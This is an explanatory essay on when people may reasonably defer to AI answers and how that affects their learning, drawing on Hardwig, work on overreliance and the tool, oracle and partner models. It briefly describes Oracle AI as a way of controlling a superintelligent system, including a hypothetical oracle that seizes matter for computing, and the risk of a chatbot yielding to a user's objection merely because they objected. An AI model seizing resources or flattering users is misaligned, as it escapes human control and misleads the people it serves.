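# Relying on AI in reasoning: when deference is justified and what it does to human learning

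## What it means to rely on an AI's reasoning

People rely on an AI's reasoning when they act on a conclusion, explanation or piece of advice that an AI system produced and that they did not work out themselves. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce new text, and most people encounter them as chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half use chatbots and that 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. Philosophers working in social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge from one another, ask when it is reasonable to take an AI's answer on trust. Psychologists, computer scientists and education researchers run experiments to see what people do with AI answers and what they can still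 do without them.

*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), which combines a survey of developers with 20 interviews, describes one developer who used AI to build a project in unfamiliar languages and frameworks. The developer could check that the program behaved properly but could not check its code.

Suppose a developer's program starts to crash whenever two people log in at once. The AI proposes a dozen changed lines, the developer runs them, the crash stops, and the developer keeps them. The developer has relied on the AI, because *reliance* is acting or judging on the basis of an AI's output, whatever one's attitude to it. *Deference* is narrower: it means adopting a source's answer because the source gave it, in place of one's own judgment. The developer isn't deferring about whether the crash has stopped, because they watched the program run. But they would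 be deferring if they accepted that the new lines are a sound repair and don't merely hide the fault or open a security hole, since their only reason to believe this is that the AI wrote them.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice, treats trust as an attitude in the user and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record. It points out that someone may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. The developers in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* seem to be in a similar position. Only 44.5% mostly or completely trusted unmodified AI-generated code, and 89.8% reported always or often verifying it, though one interviewee admitted to sometimes submitting it without adequate review, so the second figure may be too high. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor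 guide to whether people use AI well. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, also argues that a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgment.

### Epistemic dependence

The developer's position is less unusual than it looks. *Epistemic dependence* is holding a belief based on evidence that someone or something else has but the believer does not. The philosopher John Hardwig began *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with a list of his own beliefs of this kind: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because of the carburetor, that nuclear power plants were not safe enough. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them but not for all of them, and he suspected that he lacked the mathematical ability to do it at all for relativity theory.

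Hardwig argued that a layperson can rationally believe a claim without having evidence for it. If the layperson has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe the claim, the layperson has a good reason to believe it too. This reason is peculiar because it is evidence about the expert rather than evidence for the claim. The case that smoking causes cancer gets no stronger when a layperson finds out that an oncologist has studied the matter, and a chain of people citing one another must end with somebody who did the work. According to Hardwig, evidence about the expert can be enough even if the layperson could not carry out, assess or understand the inquiry. He argued that denying this means saying that most beliefs of anyone in a complex society are irrational, and that people become less rational as their society finds out more.

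Experts are in the same position for most of their working lives. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported measurements of short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then split into five groups to measure 300,000 events and isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or in cases like this only the community as a whole knows it.

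Hardwig also drew a stronger conclusion, that where expert opinion exists, a rational layperson should usually not make up their own mind. This doesn't follow from dependence alone, since one can accept that everyone relies on others and still think that one's own reasons should count for something. Hardwig allowed exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues, and when the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend belief if possible.

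Whether a developer is right to believe an AI's answer that they cannot verify depends on how good their reasons are for thinking that the AI gets this sort of question right. A common complaint about AI treats believing the unverified answer as a fault in itself, but by that standard believing one's doctor would be a fault too.

### What changes when the source is an AI

Hardwig's experts become experts through sustained, systematic inquiry, which leaves signs a layperson can look for, such as a degree, a post, or colleagues who would object to a blunder. The equivalent for a language model is not obvious. In the Google paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply Hardwig's point to AI and note that philosophers dispute whether AI systems have justified beliefs. They set that dispute aside and look at how the systems perform, with demonstrated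 competence as one of their conditions for trust. On this approach, a user's good reason for relying on a system would largely be its record of right answers to questions of the relevant kind, which is harder to obtain than it sounds.

One difficulty is that a chatbot's breadth makes it hard to tell where its competence stops. A cardiologist doesn't offer to prepare tax returns, so a patient has a rough idea of the limits of the doctor's expertise. A chatbot answers cardiac and tax questions within seconds and in the same tone. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this generality can create an illusion of universal competence, made worse because models produce fabrications in the same fluent, confident language as facts. The speed can also leave users fewer chances to notice a bad source than they had when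 they did each step of the research separately. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) observe in *Position* that AI systems can combine searching, filtering, synthesis and presentation in one interface.

AI reasoning can also be *opaque*, meaning that users, and often developers, cannot follow how a system reached its output. Marchal and colleagues give the example that when a model summarises conflicting sources, how it weighs them remains largely hidden. Hardwig's layperson could not follow the expert's reasoning either, but could ask other experts who were able to follow it. Asking a second AI may be a weaker check than asking a second doctor, since models trained on overlapping data can make the same mistakes.

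Accuracy also varies from task to task in ways that people do not expect. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their chance of getting all four variants right four times each averaged only 85.8%. The researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had answered wrong during screening, so the results are a poor guide to error rates on ordinary questions. Human raters got 90.8% on the original prompt of each family, which suggests that the best models are no more error-prone than people on any one attempt. The bigger problem is that people who have seen a model do advanced mathematics are unlikely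 to check its answers to easy questions like these.

The pattern of a model's strengths and weaknesses also changes between versions. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call a model "jagged" if its strengths and weaknesses differ markedly from the human pattern, and measure this in standard deviations from average human performance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about two standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics test and about one below it on visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored about half a standard deviation above the average on the same puzzles. A user who had learned not to rely on the older model for visual puzzles would soon have found that lesson out of date.

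An AI model's accuracy can change while its name stays the same. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a set of 68 cases under rules with nested exceptions (something is required unless one condition holds, unless another overrides it). In March 2026 the model got seven wrong, and when the researchers ran each of those seven ten more times, it was wrong every time. By April, the error rate under the same model name had fallen from about 10% to 1.5%. The three researchers work for a company that sells a competing rule-checking product, which is a reason for caution, though the change they report is an improvement in their competitor. Users got no notice of the change, and they would have had none if accuracy had fallen instead.

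### Words for reliance that goes wrong

*Overreliance* is following an AI when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-generated code that has a security flaw. *Underreliance* is rejecting an AI when it is right, as when a doctor dismisses a correct diagnosis from an AI because its suggestion last week was wrong. A policy of always accepting or always rejecting the AI's answers prevents one error but causes the other. A user who accepts everything from an AI that is right 19 times in 20 never underrelies, but overrelies on one answer in every 20. To do better, the user must be able to tell the wrong answer from the right ones.

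*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. An AI is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The term also applies to users. A student who feels sure of ten AI answers is badly calibrated if only six are correct.

The other two terms concern what happens to the person. *Cognitive offloading* means handing a mental task to an external aid. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, give the example of using a calendar instead of remembering an appointment. Offloading doesn't always help, even in the short run. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of developers trying to understand code with AI help, some participants read the AI's output and barely looked at the code. One of them reported that this took longer and left out vital information.

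*Unassisted performance* is how well a person does a task without the AI, such as a pupil's mark in an exam taken without a chatbot. It can be surprisingly poor. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes a student whose AI-generated code worked well at first, but who struggled to understand even the simplest syntax of the language when they wanted to change the code.

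### The right answer now and the ability to find it later

Deferring to an AI raises two questions that need separate answers. One is whether it makes the current answer more likely to be right, and the other is whether it leaves the person more or less able to reason later.

A good chatbot is probably right about school algebra more often than a pupil is, so copying its answers makes the pupil's homework more likely to be correct. But the teacher already has the answers and sets the homework to make the pupil better at algebra, and copying removes the practice. Experiments on AI help during practice can test how much learning is lost and whether some kinds of help avoid the loss.

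A pharmacist might ask an AI system whether a new prescription interacts with any of the nine drugs a patient already takes. If the system catches more interactions than the pharmacist would from memory, deferring makes the patient safer, which is the purpose of the check. The pharmacist may lose very little, since rare interactions come up too seldom for practice to keep them in memory, and might even learn something from reading the warning. Deferring improves the answer in both cases, but it leaves the pupil worse off and the pharmacist about the same. The pharmacist could end up worse off too after years of handing over every check, including the routine ones. The effect on each of them also depends on whether they use the AI as a tool, an oracle or a cooperative partner.

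Experimental evidence supports treating the questions separately. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 participants each, in which offloading improved performance on the task at hand but lowered scores on an unexpected memory test. When participants knew about the test and still had to offload, the harm almost disappeared. What participants were trying to remember seems to have mattered more than the offloading itself.

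Oertel and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the developer's case above. Thirty-five students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chatbot, then searched both for errors the experimenter had planted. They programmed significantly faster with the chatbot. When looking for errors, they were on average 20% faster on the code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the errors. Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well. The study was small, used very short programs, and measured how well people understood one piece of code, not their skill at programming. Still, it suggests that some of the time saved in writing code may be lost when somebody has to repair it.

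Calculators have probably made people somewhat slower at mental arithmetic, but Ibrahim and colleagues see an argument for not worrying much about this, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and errors usually do little harm. They think language models are different because the models are not yet reliably correct across everything people use them for, and because the skills at stake include critical reasoning and judgment. People need these skills to notice when an AI is wrong, so if the skills weaken, people later become less accurate as well.

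Oertel and colleagues summarise a survey of 299 science and engineering students by Choudhuri and colleagues, who propose a cycle in which repeated delegation weakens students' ability to work alone, so they delegate more. Students in the survey who used AI routinely and trusted it tended to reflect less and think less critically. This association doesn't establish which came first, since students who were already less inclined to reflect may have been more willing to delegate.

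## AI as tool, oracle or cooperative partner

A student who gets stuck can give a chatbot one calculation, give it the whole question, or discuss the question with it. These uses fit three different models of the AI's role. In the *tool model*, the AI carries out a step that the user has chosen and can check. In the *oracle model*, it returns an answer that the user accepts or rejects as a whole. In the *partner model*, the AI and the user work on a problem together, each responding to the other's reasons. All three ideas are older than chatbots or come from other debates, so the original versions don't fit chatbot use exactly.

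### The tool

In *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, the philosopher Ramón Alvarado (2022) classes AI as an epistemic technology, meaning one whose built-in purpose is to enhance people's capacities as knowers. Keeping a laboratory going through the night isn't enough to make a coffee machine an epistemic technology. The published version of the paper gives three grounds for classing AI this way: developers make it for settings such as inquiry, to work on material such as data, through operations such as prediction and analysis. Alvarado thinks this combination sets AI apart even from other epistemic technologies.

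Classifying AI as an instrument limits the kind of trust that could make sense. People trust a friend partly because the friend cares about them, and nobody should trust an instrument for that reason. Alvarado holds that if AI deserves any trust, it is only trust in its capacity to deliver knowledge, and he leaves open whether it deserves even that.

The tool model is stricter than Alvarado's account of epistemic technologies. On his account, a program that predicts disease from scans qualifies even if the doctor using it cannot check the prediction. To be a tool in the stricter sense, the program has to do a step that the doctor chose and can verify. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, argues for designing AI along roughly these lines. He objects to systems that "recommend and defend", which produce a conclusion and then explain it. He prefers tools that are "pre-conclusive" and "directable".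 A pre-conclusive tool supplies evidence and trade-offs, and the person draws the conclusion. With a directable tool, the person decides where and when the AI contributes. A doctor who suspected pneumonia would ask such a tool for the evidence against pneumonia rather than a diagnosis.

### The oracle

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an Oracle AI as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* entry credits Nick Bostrom with the name. The paper examines this restriction as a way to control a future system far more intelligent than people, whose goals might be flawed, and concludes that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. In an extreme example from the LessWrong entry, an oracle works out that it could answer more accurately if it turned all the matter around it into computing hardware.

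The 2012 definition of Oracle AI restricts what the system may do, whereas the oracle model describes what the user does with the answer. A chatbot that can book flights is not an Oracle AI under that definition, but a traveller who asks it whether they need a visa and takes its "no" as settled is still treating it as an oracle. Conversely, a system that only answers questions can take part in a long argument if the user keeps asking.

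Calling an AI an "oracle" doesn't settle whether its user is reasonable to accept its answer. The term may sound like an insult to the user, but Hardwig's layperson treats an oncologist in much the same way.

### The partner

The partner model goes back at least to Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), which contrasts symbiosis with what North had earlier called "mechanically extended man". In that arrangement, the human operator supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, and the machine only extends an arm or an eye. Licklider wanted a relationship more like the one between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, in which the tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree for food.

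Part of his case came from 1957, when he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as devoted to work. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious once he had plotted them. To compare six experiments that had each measured the same thing differently, he spent several hours converting the figures before he could read off the answer in seconds. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate.

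Licklider also argued that computers of his time could only solve problems that somebody had already formulated, and that formulating the problem is often the hard part. He therefore wanted more than a better tool. He wanted a computer that would help people formulate problems, by exposing flaws in their reasoning or revealing unexpected turns in the solution. They might then discover that they had been asking the wrong question.

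Licklider still saw the computer as a junior partner. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer would do the routine work in between and have "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching. He also thought the arrangement was temporary, since machines might in time outdo the human brain at most of the tasks then thought to require one. He guessed that the partnership would take five years to develop and be useful for 15, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

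If the only reason for a person to work with an AI is that each is better at some things, that reason weakens as the AI gets better at everything. A student who wants to learn the work would still have a reason to take part.

Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, revived the idea for language models. They note that Steve Jobs called computers "bicycles for the mind" and that companies now sell "copilots", and they ask what a system would need in order to deserve the second name. Their answer has three conditions:

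- *You understand me.* The AI grasps the user's goals, plans, limits and possibly false beliefs, and adapts when it works with a child instead of an expert.
- *I understand you.* The AI acts and communicates in ways that the user can follow.
- *We understand the world.* Both sides are accurate about the subject and share a picture of the task.

A programming assistant that completes lines of code correctly may still fail the first condition, because it can do this without inferring what the programmer is trying to build. Collins and colleagues doubted in 2024 that training language models on ever more human text and feedback would reliably meet all three conditions. They proposed building systems with explicit models of the user and the world. The systems would update these models by Bayesian inference, giving more weight to the hypotheses that best predicted what they had just observed.

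### One problem handled three ways

Suppose a teacher sets this question. One person in 100 has a certain disease. A test detects 80% of people who have it and wrongly flags 10% of people who don't. Somebody picked at random tests positive. How likely are they to have the disease?

Among 1,000 people, ten have the disease and eight of those test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 99 also test positive. So eight of the 107 positive results are correct, or about 7.5%.

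A student who uses the AI as a tool works out that the answer is the number of correct positives divided by the number of all positives, and asks the AI to do the division. The student can check the result with a calculator and has practised everything except the arithmetic. The danger is that the student sets up the wrong calculation and the AI carries it out. If the student forgets how rare the disease is and writes 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), the AI will return 89%, which is wrong even though the division is right. A chatbot may well point out the mistake, but then it is doing more than the step the student chose.

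A student who uses the AI as an oracle gives it the whole question and gets back 7.5%. The teacher has already framed the problem, so the student decides only whether to accept the answer. To check it, the student must either solve the problem or judge how reliable the AI is on questions like this, and that judgement is about the only thing they practise. The AI will often include a worked solution, but this changes little if the student skips to the last line. A student who reads the solution prepared to reject any line of it is no longer using the AI as an oracle.

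With the AI as a partner, the student begins by suggesting an answer of 80%, because the test detects 80% of cases. The AI replies that 80% is the share of sick people who test positive, whereas the question asks what share of positive results are correct, and suggests counting through 1,000 people. The student finds that eight of 107 positive results are correct, or about 7.5%, but then objects that people usually take a test because they have symptoms. The objection is good, because if one in five of those tested had the disease, 160 of the 240 positive results would be correct, or about 67%. The AI should concede this and add that the question specified somebody picked at random, so 7.5% stands. The student has now practised framing, counting and spotting a hidden assumption. But they have more to check than before, including whether the AI conceded because the objection was good or just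 because they objected.

The example also shows what Collins and colleagues' first condition requires. To reply usefully to "80%", the AI must guess which mistake produced it. A student who mixed up the two percentages would almost certainly say 80%, while one who made an arithmetic error could have given nearly any number. The answer is therefore strong evidence of a mix-up, so explaining long division again would waste time.

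A doctor with an unclear lung scan can use an AI as a tool to measure a shadow, as an oracle to say whether the shadow is cancer, or as a partner to discuss whether the patient's pneumonia last month explains it. These uses differ most clearly when the doctor and the AI disagree. A doctor who doubts a measurement can take it again, but one who doubts a verdict has to decide whether to believe the AI or their own judgment. Discussion can reveal the source of the disagreement, which may just be that the AI had no record of the pneumonia. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* argues that doctors have to consider the AI's role before deciding how to handle a disagreement, and that some disagreements are valuable.

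An AI that discusses a problem can mislead its user in ways that an AI that only takes measurements cannot. *Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships* (Oktar, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a poorly trained medical partner that leads a doctor to consider diseases that are common worldwide but rare in the area, which slows down an urgent diagnosis.

### Relations, not kinds of system

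The same chatbot could have filled every role in these examples. Within an hour, and with no change to the software, a student might use it to convert units, ask it for the date of a treaty and copy down the answer, and then argue with it about an essay. "Tool", "oracle" and "partner" describe how a user relates to a system during a piece of work. It therefore makes little sense to ask which one ChatGPT really is, just as a colleague who proofreads one paper and co-authors another isn't really one or the other.

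A program that returns a risk score and accepts no reply can't be a partner. Design also influences how people use a system, which is why Koon cares whether the recommendation comes first. That use can change without anyone deciding to change it. A tired student who has been arguing with a chatbot may just ask for the answer, and from then on is using it as an oracle, though the conversation looks much the same on the screen. Finding out how a person relies on AI would therefore require looking at what they do with each reply, not just which product they use or how long they spend with it.

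### Does partnership need shared goals and accountability?

Two people who write a paper together usually share an aim, stand by their claims and take the blame if those claims are false. It is far from clear that an AI does any of these things, and several philosophers think "partner" is too strong a word for it.

In *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, Buccella argues that science can be a source of authoritative knowledge only because humans share goals, experiences and aspirations. Buccella is arguing against replacing scientists or automating science completely. The argument applies less to a partnership like Licklider's, in which a human scientist supplies the goals.

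Commitment is harder for the human to supply. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a language model's outputs fall short of knowledge because they lack reflective regulation, resistance to revision and normative commitment. Normative commitment means, roughly, having to defend or retract what one has asserted. A colleague who said 7.5% yesterday and says 67% today owes an explanation, whereas a chatbot in a new conversation may have no access to what it said yesterday. The paper nevertheless proposes a "Knowledge-Building Partner" that supports inquiry without claiming epistemic authority, while people keep reflective control.

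On accountability, Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the widely accepted view that scientists rely on work they can't check by trusting the colleagues who did it. With an opaque AI, there may be nobody who understands how it reached the result, and so nobody to trust in this way. *Of Opaque Oracles* uses AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to argue that scientists can rely on an opaque system without that sort of trust. This supports the oracle model more than the partner model, since it defends reliance without trust between people. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue instead that when a person successfully makes an AI system their own, the two form a hybrid agent, which is the proper object of trust.

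When people reason with an AI, someone must still be accountable for mistakes. Oktar and colleagues ask who is liable for a misdiagnosis if a doctor and an AI deliberated together, and suggest keeping records of the exchange so that others can see who contributed what. A record can show that the AI first suggested the wrong diagnosis, but the AI can't be disciplined as a doctor can, for example by losing a licence.

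Dorsch and Moll (2024) take the middle position in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*. They describe people's relationships with AI as "epistemic quasi-partnerships", which are "not genuine partnerships, but useful fictions". They want AI systems that support decisions to give the reasons, counterfactuals (what would have changed the verdict) and statements of confidence that people already ask of one another. They ask only for epistemic trust, which requires that the AI can detect statistical regularities that bear on the facts, whereas moral trust would require it to be able to act for moral reasons.

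Dorsch and Moll also think a quasi-partnership is pointless unless each side makes up for the other's weaknesses. The aim is *complementarity*, where a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. They cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people guessed strangers' incomes with the help of a model. Telling participants how confident the model was helped them follow it in the right cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly because they and the model found the same cases hard.

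The fiction is sensible, but much of the evidence Dorsch and Moll review involves less than a partnership. In the income experiments, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then decided whether to switch. The model never responded to a participant's reasons, so by the definitions above it was an oracle that showed some of how it reached its predictions.

### The case for keeping AI a tool in group deliberation

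Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that language models should remain tools when groups deliberate about contested political questions. He calls a model a tool if it extends human reasoning while people keep the authority, and an "epistemic agent" if people treat its contributions as having weight of their own. He thinks current evidence doesn't justify treating models as epistemic agents.

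The evidence comes from 1,980 simulated discussions, each among five AI agents, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated, using 11 configurations of leading models. Flechtner wanted a measure that didn't depend on a correct answer, since questions such as climate policy may not have one. He used the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists had developed for human assemblies. Each participant rates a set of considerations and ranks a set of policies. For every pair of participants, one calculates how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are, both as correlations, and takes the gap between the two. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap:

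DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |similarity in considerations − similarity in preferences|

If two people's ratings correlate at 0.6 and their rankings at 0.2, the gap is 0.4 and that pair alone would give an index of 0.2. A group can disagree strongly and still get a perfect score, as long as any two members disagree about the considerations as much as they do about the policies, and a group that agrees only on a conclusion can score badly.

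The AI groups deliberated as well as people do on measures such as respect and justification. Their gains on the index were small, varied by topic and came mostly on practical rather than ethically contested questions. The groups began with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. The agents' views then moved further apart as they deliberated, whereas human participants' views tend to converge.

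Flechtner names writers on the other side, including Landemore, and Lazar and Manuali, who argue that AI could bring the quality of small-group deliberation to whole populations. A defender of AI partners could also reply that these groups contained no people. Low diversity among five AI agents is a serious problem if they replace an assembly, but it matters less if one AI joins 20 citizens who bring the diversity themselves. Collins and colleagues include debate and consensus-building among the activities suited to a thought partner, but they list diversity of opinion as an unsolved challenge in those activities, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

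The reply doesn't remove the worry, because millions of people may consult the same few models. Oktar and colleagues warn that opinions could converge if all officials used one model. They suggest varying the form of the exchange, for example by having the AI play devil's advocate. Flechtner tried something similar by giving the agents different personas, but this did not restore the human pattern. His results are good evidence against replacing an assembly with AI agents, but much weaker evidence about one person arguing with one AI, which his experiment did not test.

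Partnership in the full human sense probably requires commitments and accountability that AI systems lack. The partner model as defined here requires only that each side respond to the other's reasons, and people can test how well an AI does this. But an AI's agreement doesn't give the user the assurance that a human colleague's would, because a colleague who signs off on a diagnosis, for example, has something to lose by being wrong.

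### Is an AI more like an expert or an instrument?

Many writers defend reliance on opaque AI by comparing it to patients' trust in doctors whose reasoning they can't follow. *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (Boisseau, 2026) rejects this analogy. Experts and AI systems may both be opaque to some degree, but Boisseau denies that this makes both of them "black boxes" to which non-experts owe the same blind trust. *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, the abstract of a talk by Boisseau, also objects to presenting AI systems as able to "make decisions" or "issue diagnoses" at all.

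Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that Boisseau has misjudged the purpose of the analogy. They argue that it is meant to show an AI could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, which doesn't require the AI to be an expert. They add that AI is a new sort of case that could be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert". Duede had earlier noted that scientists often use deep learning (the technique behind language models) much as they use an instrument, to learn something new. But Duede denies that past success alone justifies believing that such a model is reliable.

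Majszak and Sartori seem right that the two categories can overlap. A chatbot can discuss its answers, as an oncologist can discuss a diagnosis but a thermometer can't discuss a reading. Like the thermometer, though, it can't be held liable for an error, as the oncologist can. Forcing it into either category therefore leaves out something a user needs to know.

Alvarado's paper contains a reason to still take Boisseau's resistance to blind trust seriously. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Alvarado replies that how much opacity people will accept depends on who is talking to whom. A patient may take a doctor's recommendation without the full reasoning, but a doctor who consults a radiologist expects more than "these usually go together". The analogy between AI and experts therefore works best for a layperson who needs an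 answer, as in the oracle model, and less well for a professional who wants to reason with the AI as with a peer.

### Whose skill grows

*A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025) considers tools and collaborators from the human user's perspective. Pragmatic understanding is shown by being able to do something rather than explain it. Stuart bases his account on skills, which he distinguishes from mere abilities. Someone with good eyesight can see an X-ray clearly, but this is no achievement, and they understand it no better than a person with slightly worse eyesight. A radiologist who can find the tumour has learned to scan, classify and judge, and has some control over doing so. On Stuart's definition, a person has pragmatic understanding of a range of possible actions when they have skills that help them achieve aims through those actions and are responsible for having those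 skills.

Stuart concludes that no current or near-future algorithm has this sort of understanding. But he argues that people can use an algorithm's abilities to increase their own skills, whether the AI serves as a tool or as a collaborator. On this view, an AI that can't understand probability could still help a student understand it.

Stuart's argument shows that both roles can raise skill, not that they usually do. He holds that a skill is better developed the more robust it is to changes in the environment. Taking the chatbot away is therefore a useful test of a student's skill. A student who can solve probability questions only with its help has a poorly developed skill, even if the homework looks good. Oktar and colleagues worry that a doctor who always relies on a thought partner may become worse at forming diagnostic hypotheses, so they recommend a similar test, in which professionals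 are assessed at regular intervals both with and without the AI.

Some uses may also take over the part of the work that people value most. Duede (2026), in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, examines two cases from mathematics and argues that computation can extend a mathematician's creative use of their expertise, while certain approaches involving AI can displace it. A mathematician who has a computer check thousands of cases still has to see that checking them would settle the question. If an AI also finds the approach, the result may be just as correct, but the mathematician uses less of the skill they trained for.

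### What each model predicts

The three models lead to different, testable predictions about how people will rely on AI. On the oracle model, an explanation mainly helps the user decide whether to accept the answer, so a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer should do harm. It may also give people the illusions of understanding described in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024). On the partner model, the user and the AI have to explain their reasoning to each other, so a user who offers no reasons should gain little. Explanation matters least on the tool model, because the user can check the result directly, but a user who chose the wrong step has no protection.

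The models share the assumption that people maintain the skills they practise and lose some of those they hand over to AI, but they differ on which skills people hand over.

| | Tool | Oracle | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanation** | Matters little if the user can check the result; can't correct a badly chosen step | Helps only if it lets the user tell right answers from wrong ones | Goes both ways; the user must be able to challenge it and get a relevant reply |
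| **Trust** | Rests on checking the step | Rests on the system's record on similar questions | Rises and falls claim by claim; agreement counts for little if the AI gives way too easily |
| **Deference** | Small, and limited to the step if the user leaves it unchecked | Complete whenever the user accepts the answer on the AI's word | Partial; grows if the user stops offering reasons |
| **Skill** | The user keeps practising how to frame the problem and may lose the delegated step | The user practises judging the source and may lose the ability to solve the problem | The user can improve at the whole task, provided they do a real share of the reasoning |

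## When deferring to an AI is justified

Whether a student should accept an AI's answer without reading the solution depends on how much better the AI is at such questions, and on how the student should treat any reasons of their own for doubting the answer. Philosophers debated both points about human authorities before they turned to AI.

An *epistemic authority* is a source substantially better placed than the person consulting it to get the answer right in some domain. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes this from expertise, which requires being ahead of most people. A second-year medical student can therefore be an authority on anatomy for her parents without being an expert.

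### Can an AI be an epistemic authority?

On the standard view, an authority knows or understands much more than a novice does. Knowledge requires belief, so if language models have no beliefs, they can't be authorities however often they are right. Rico Hauswald, in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), observed that people nevertheless relate to chatbots much as novices relate to experts. According to Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Hauswald saw three ways to resolve this: deny that the models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the standard view. On his revised view, a user defers to a model by treating its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to settle what to believe. Outputs can play this role if they are reliably related to the truth, even if the model believes nothing.

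Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's definition is far too broad. A tree's rings reliably indicate its age, so the definition would make them an epistemic authority. Bell would rather leave the concept alone and reason about an AI as if it were a human witness, unless some difference between the two matters to the question. The objection to the definition is fair, but it doesn't affect the advice about when to defer. Anyone who can count the rings should believe the count over their own guess, whether or not the rings qualify as an authority.

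Mizrahi makes two arguments against AI authority. The first is that language models may be "bullshit machines", in the philosophers' sense of bullshit as talk that shows no concern for truth. But a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people are right to believe its readings. A model's lack of concern for truth would matter only if it made the model wrong too often. The second argument is that language models can't take responsibility for what they produce, which bears more on who is accountable for an error than on how likely the error is.

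Ferrario and colleagues deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise, because they think it requires understanding and intellectual abilities that the systems lack. But they think a hybrid of a person and an AI can be both an expert and an authority. *New Publication*, a summary of their paper by the University of Zurich institute IBME, adds that an AI can hold weak authority in certain contexts, which brings their view closer to Hauswald's. If a system spots tumours on scans more often than a radiologist does, Hauswald could call it an authority for that radiologist. Ferrario and colleagues would reserve the word "expert" for the radiologist who has learned to work with the system, but neither view gives the radiologist a reason to ignore its output.

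Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, start from Popowicz's view that doctors owe their authority to the scientific method behind medical practice, and argue that medical AI uses a different method. If they are right, an AI doesn't acquire a doctor's authority just by being more accurate. But a patient who only wants to know whether a shadow on a scan is cancer may still do best to believe the more accurate source.

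Hauswald's functional sense of authority, then, seems to be enough for deciding what to believe. To count as an authority in this sense, Lange requires that a system have at least sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when something has gone wrong. He thinks few current systems would easily qualify, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical testing. A general chatbot's accuracy is so uneven that it may be an authority for a given user on one question and not on the next.

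### Replacing one's own reasons

When an AI does qualify as an authority, a user may still have reasons of their own. *Preemption* is the view that the authority's verdict should replace those reasons. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends this view for human authorities and models it on Joseph Raz's account of political authority. Roughly, Raz held that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. For example, a driver who wants to avoid a flood will probably do better by obeying a police diversion than by guessing which roads are dry.

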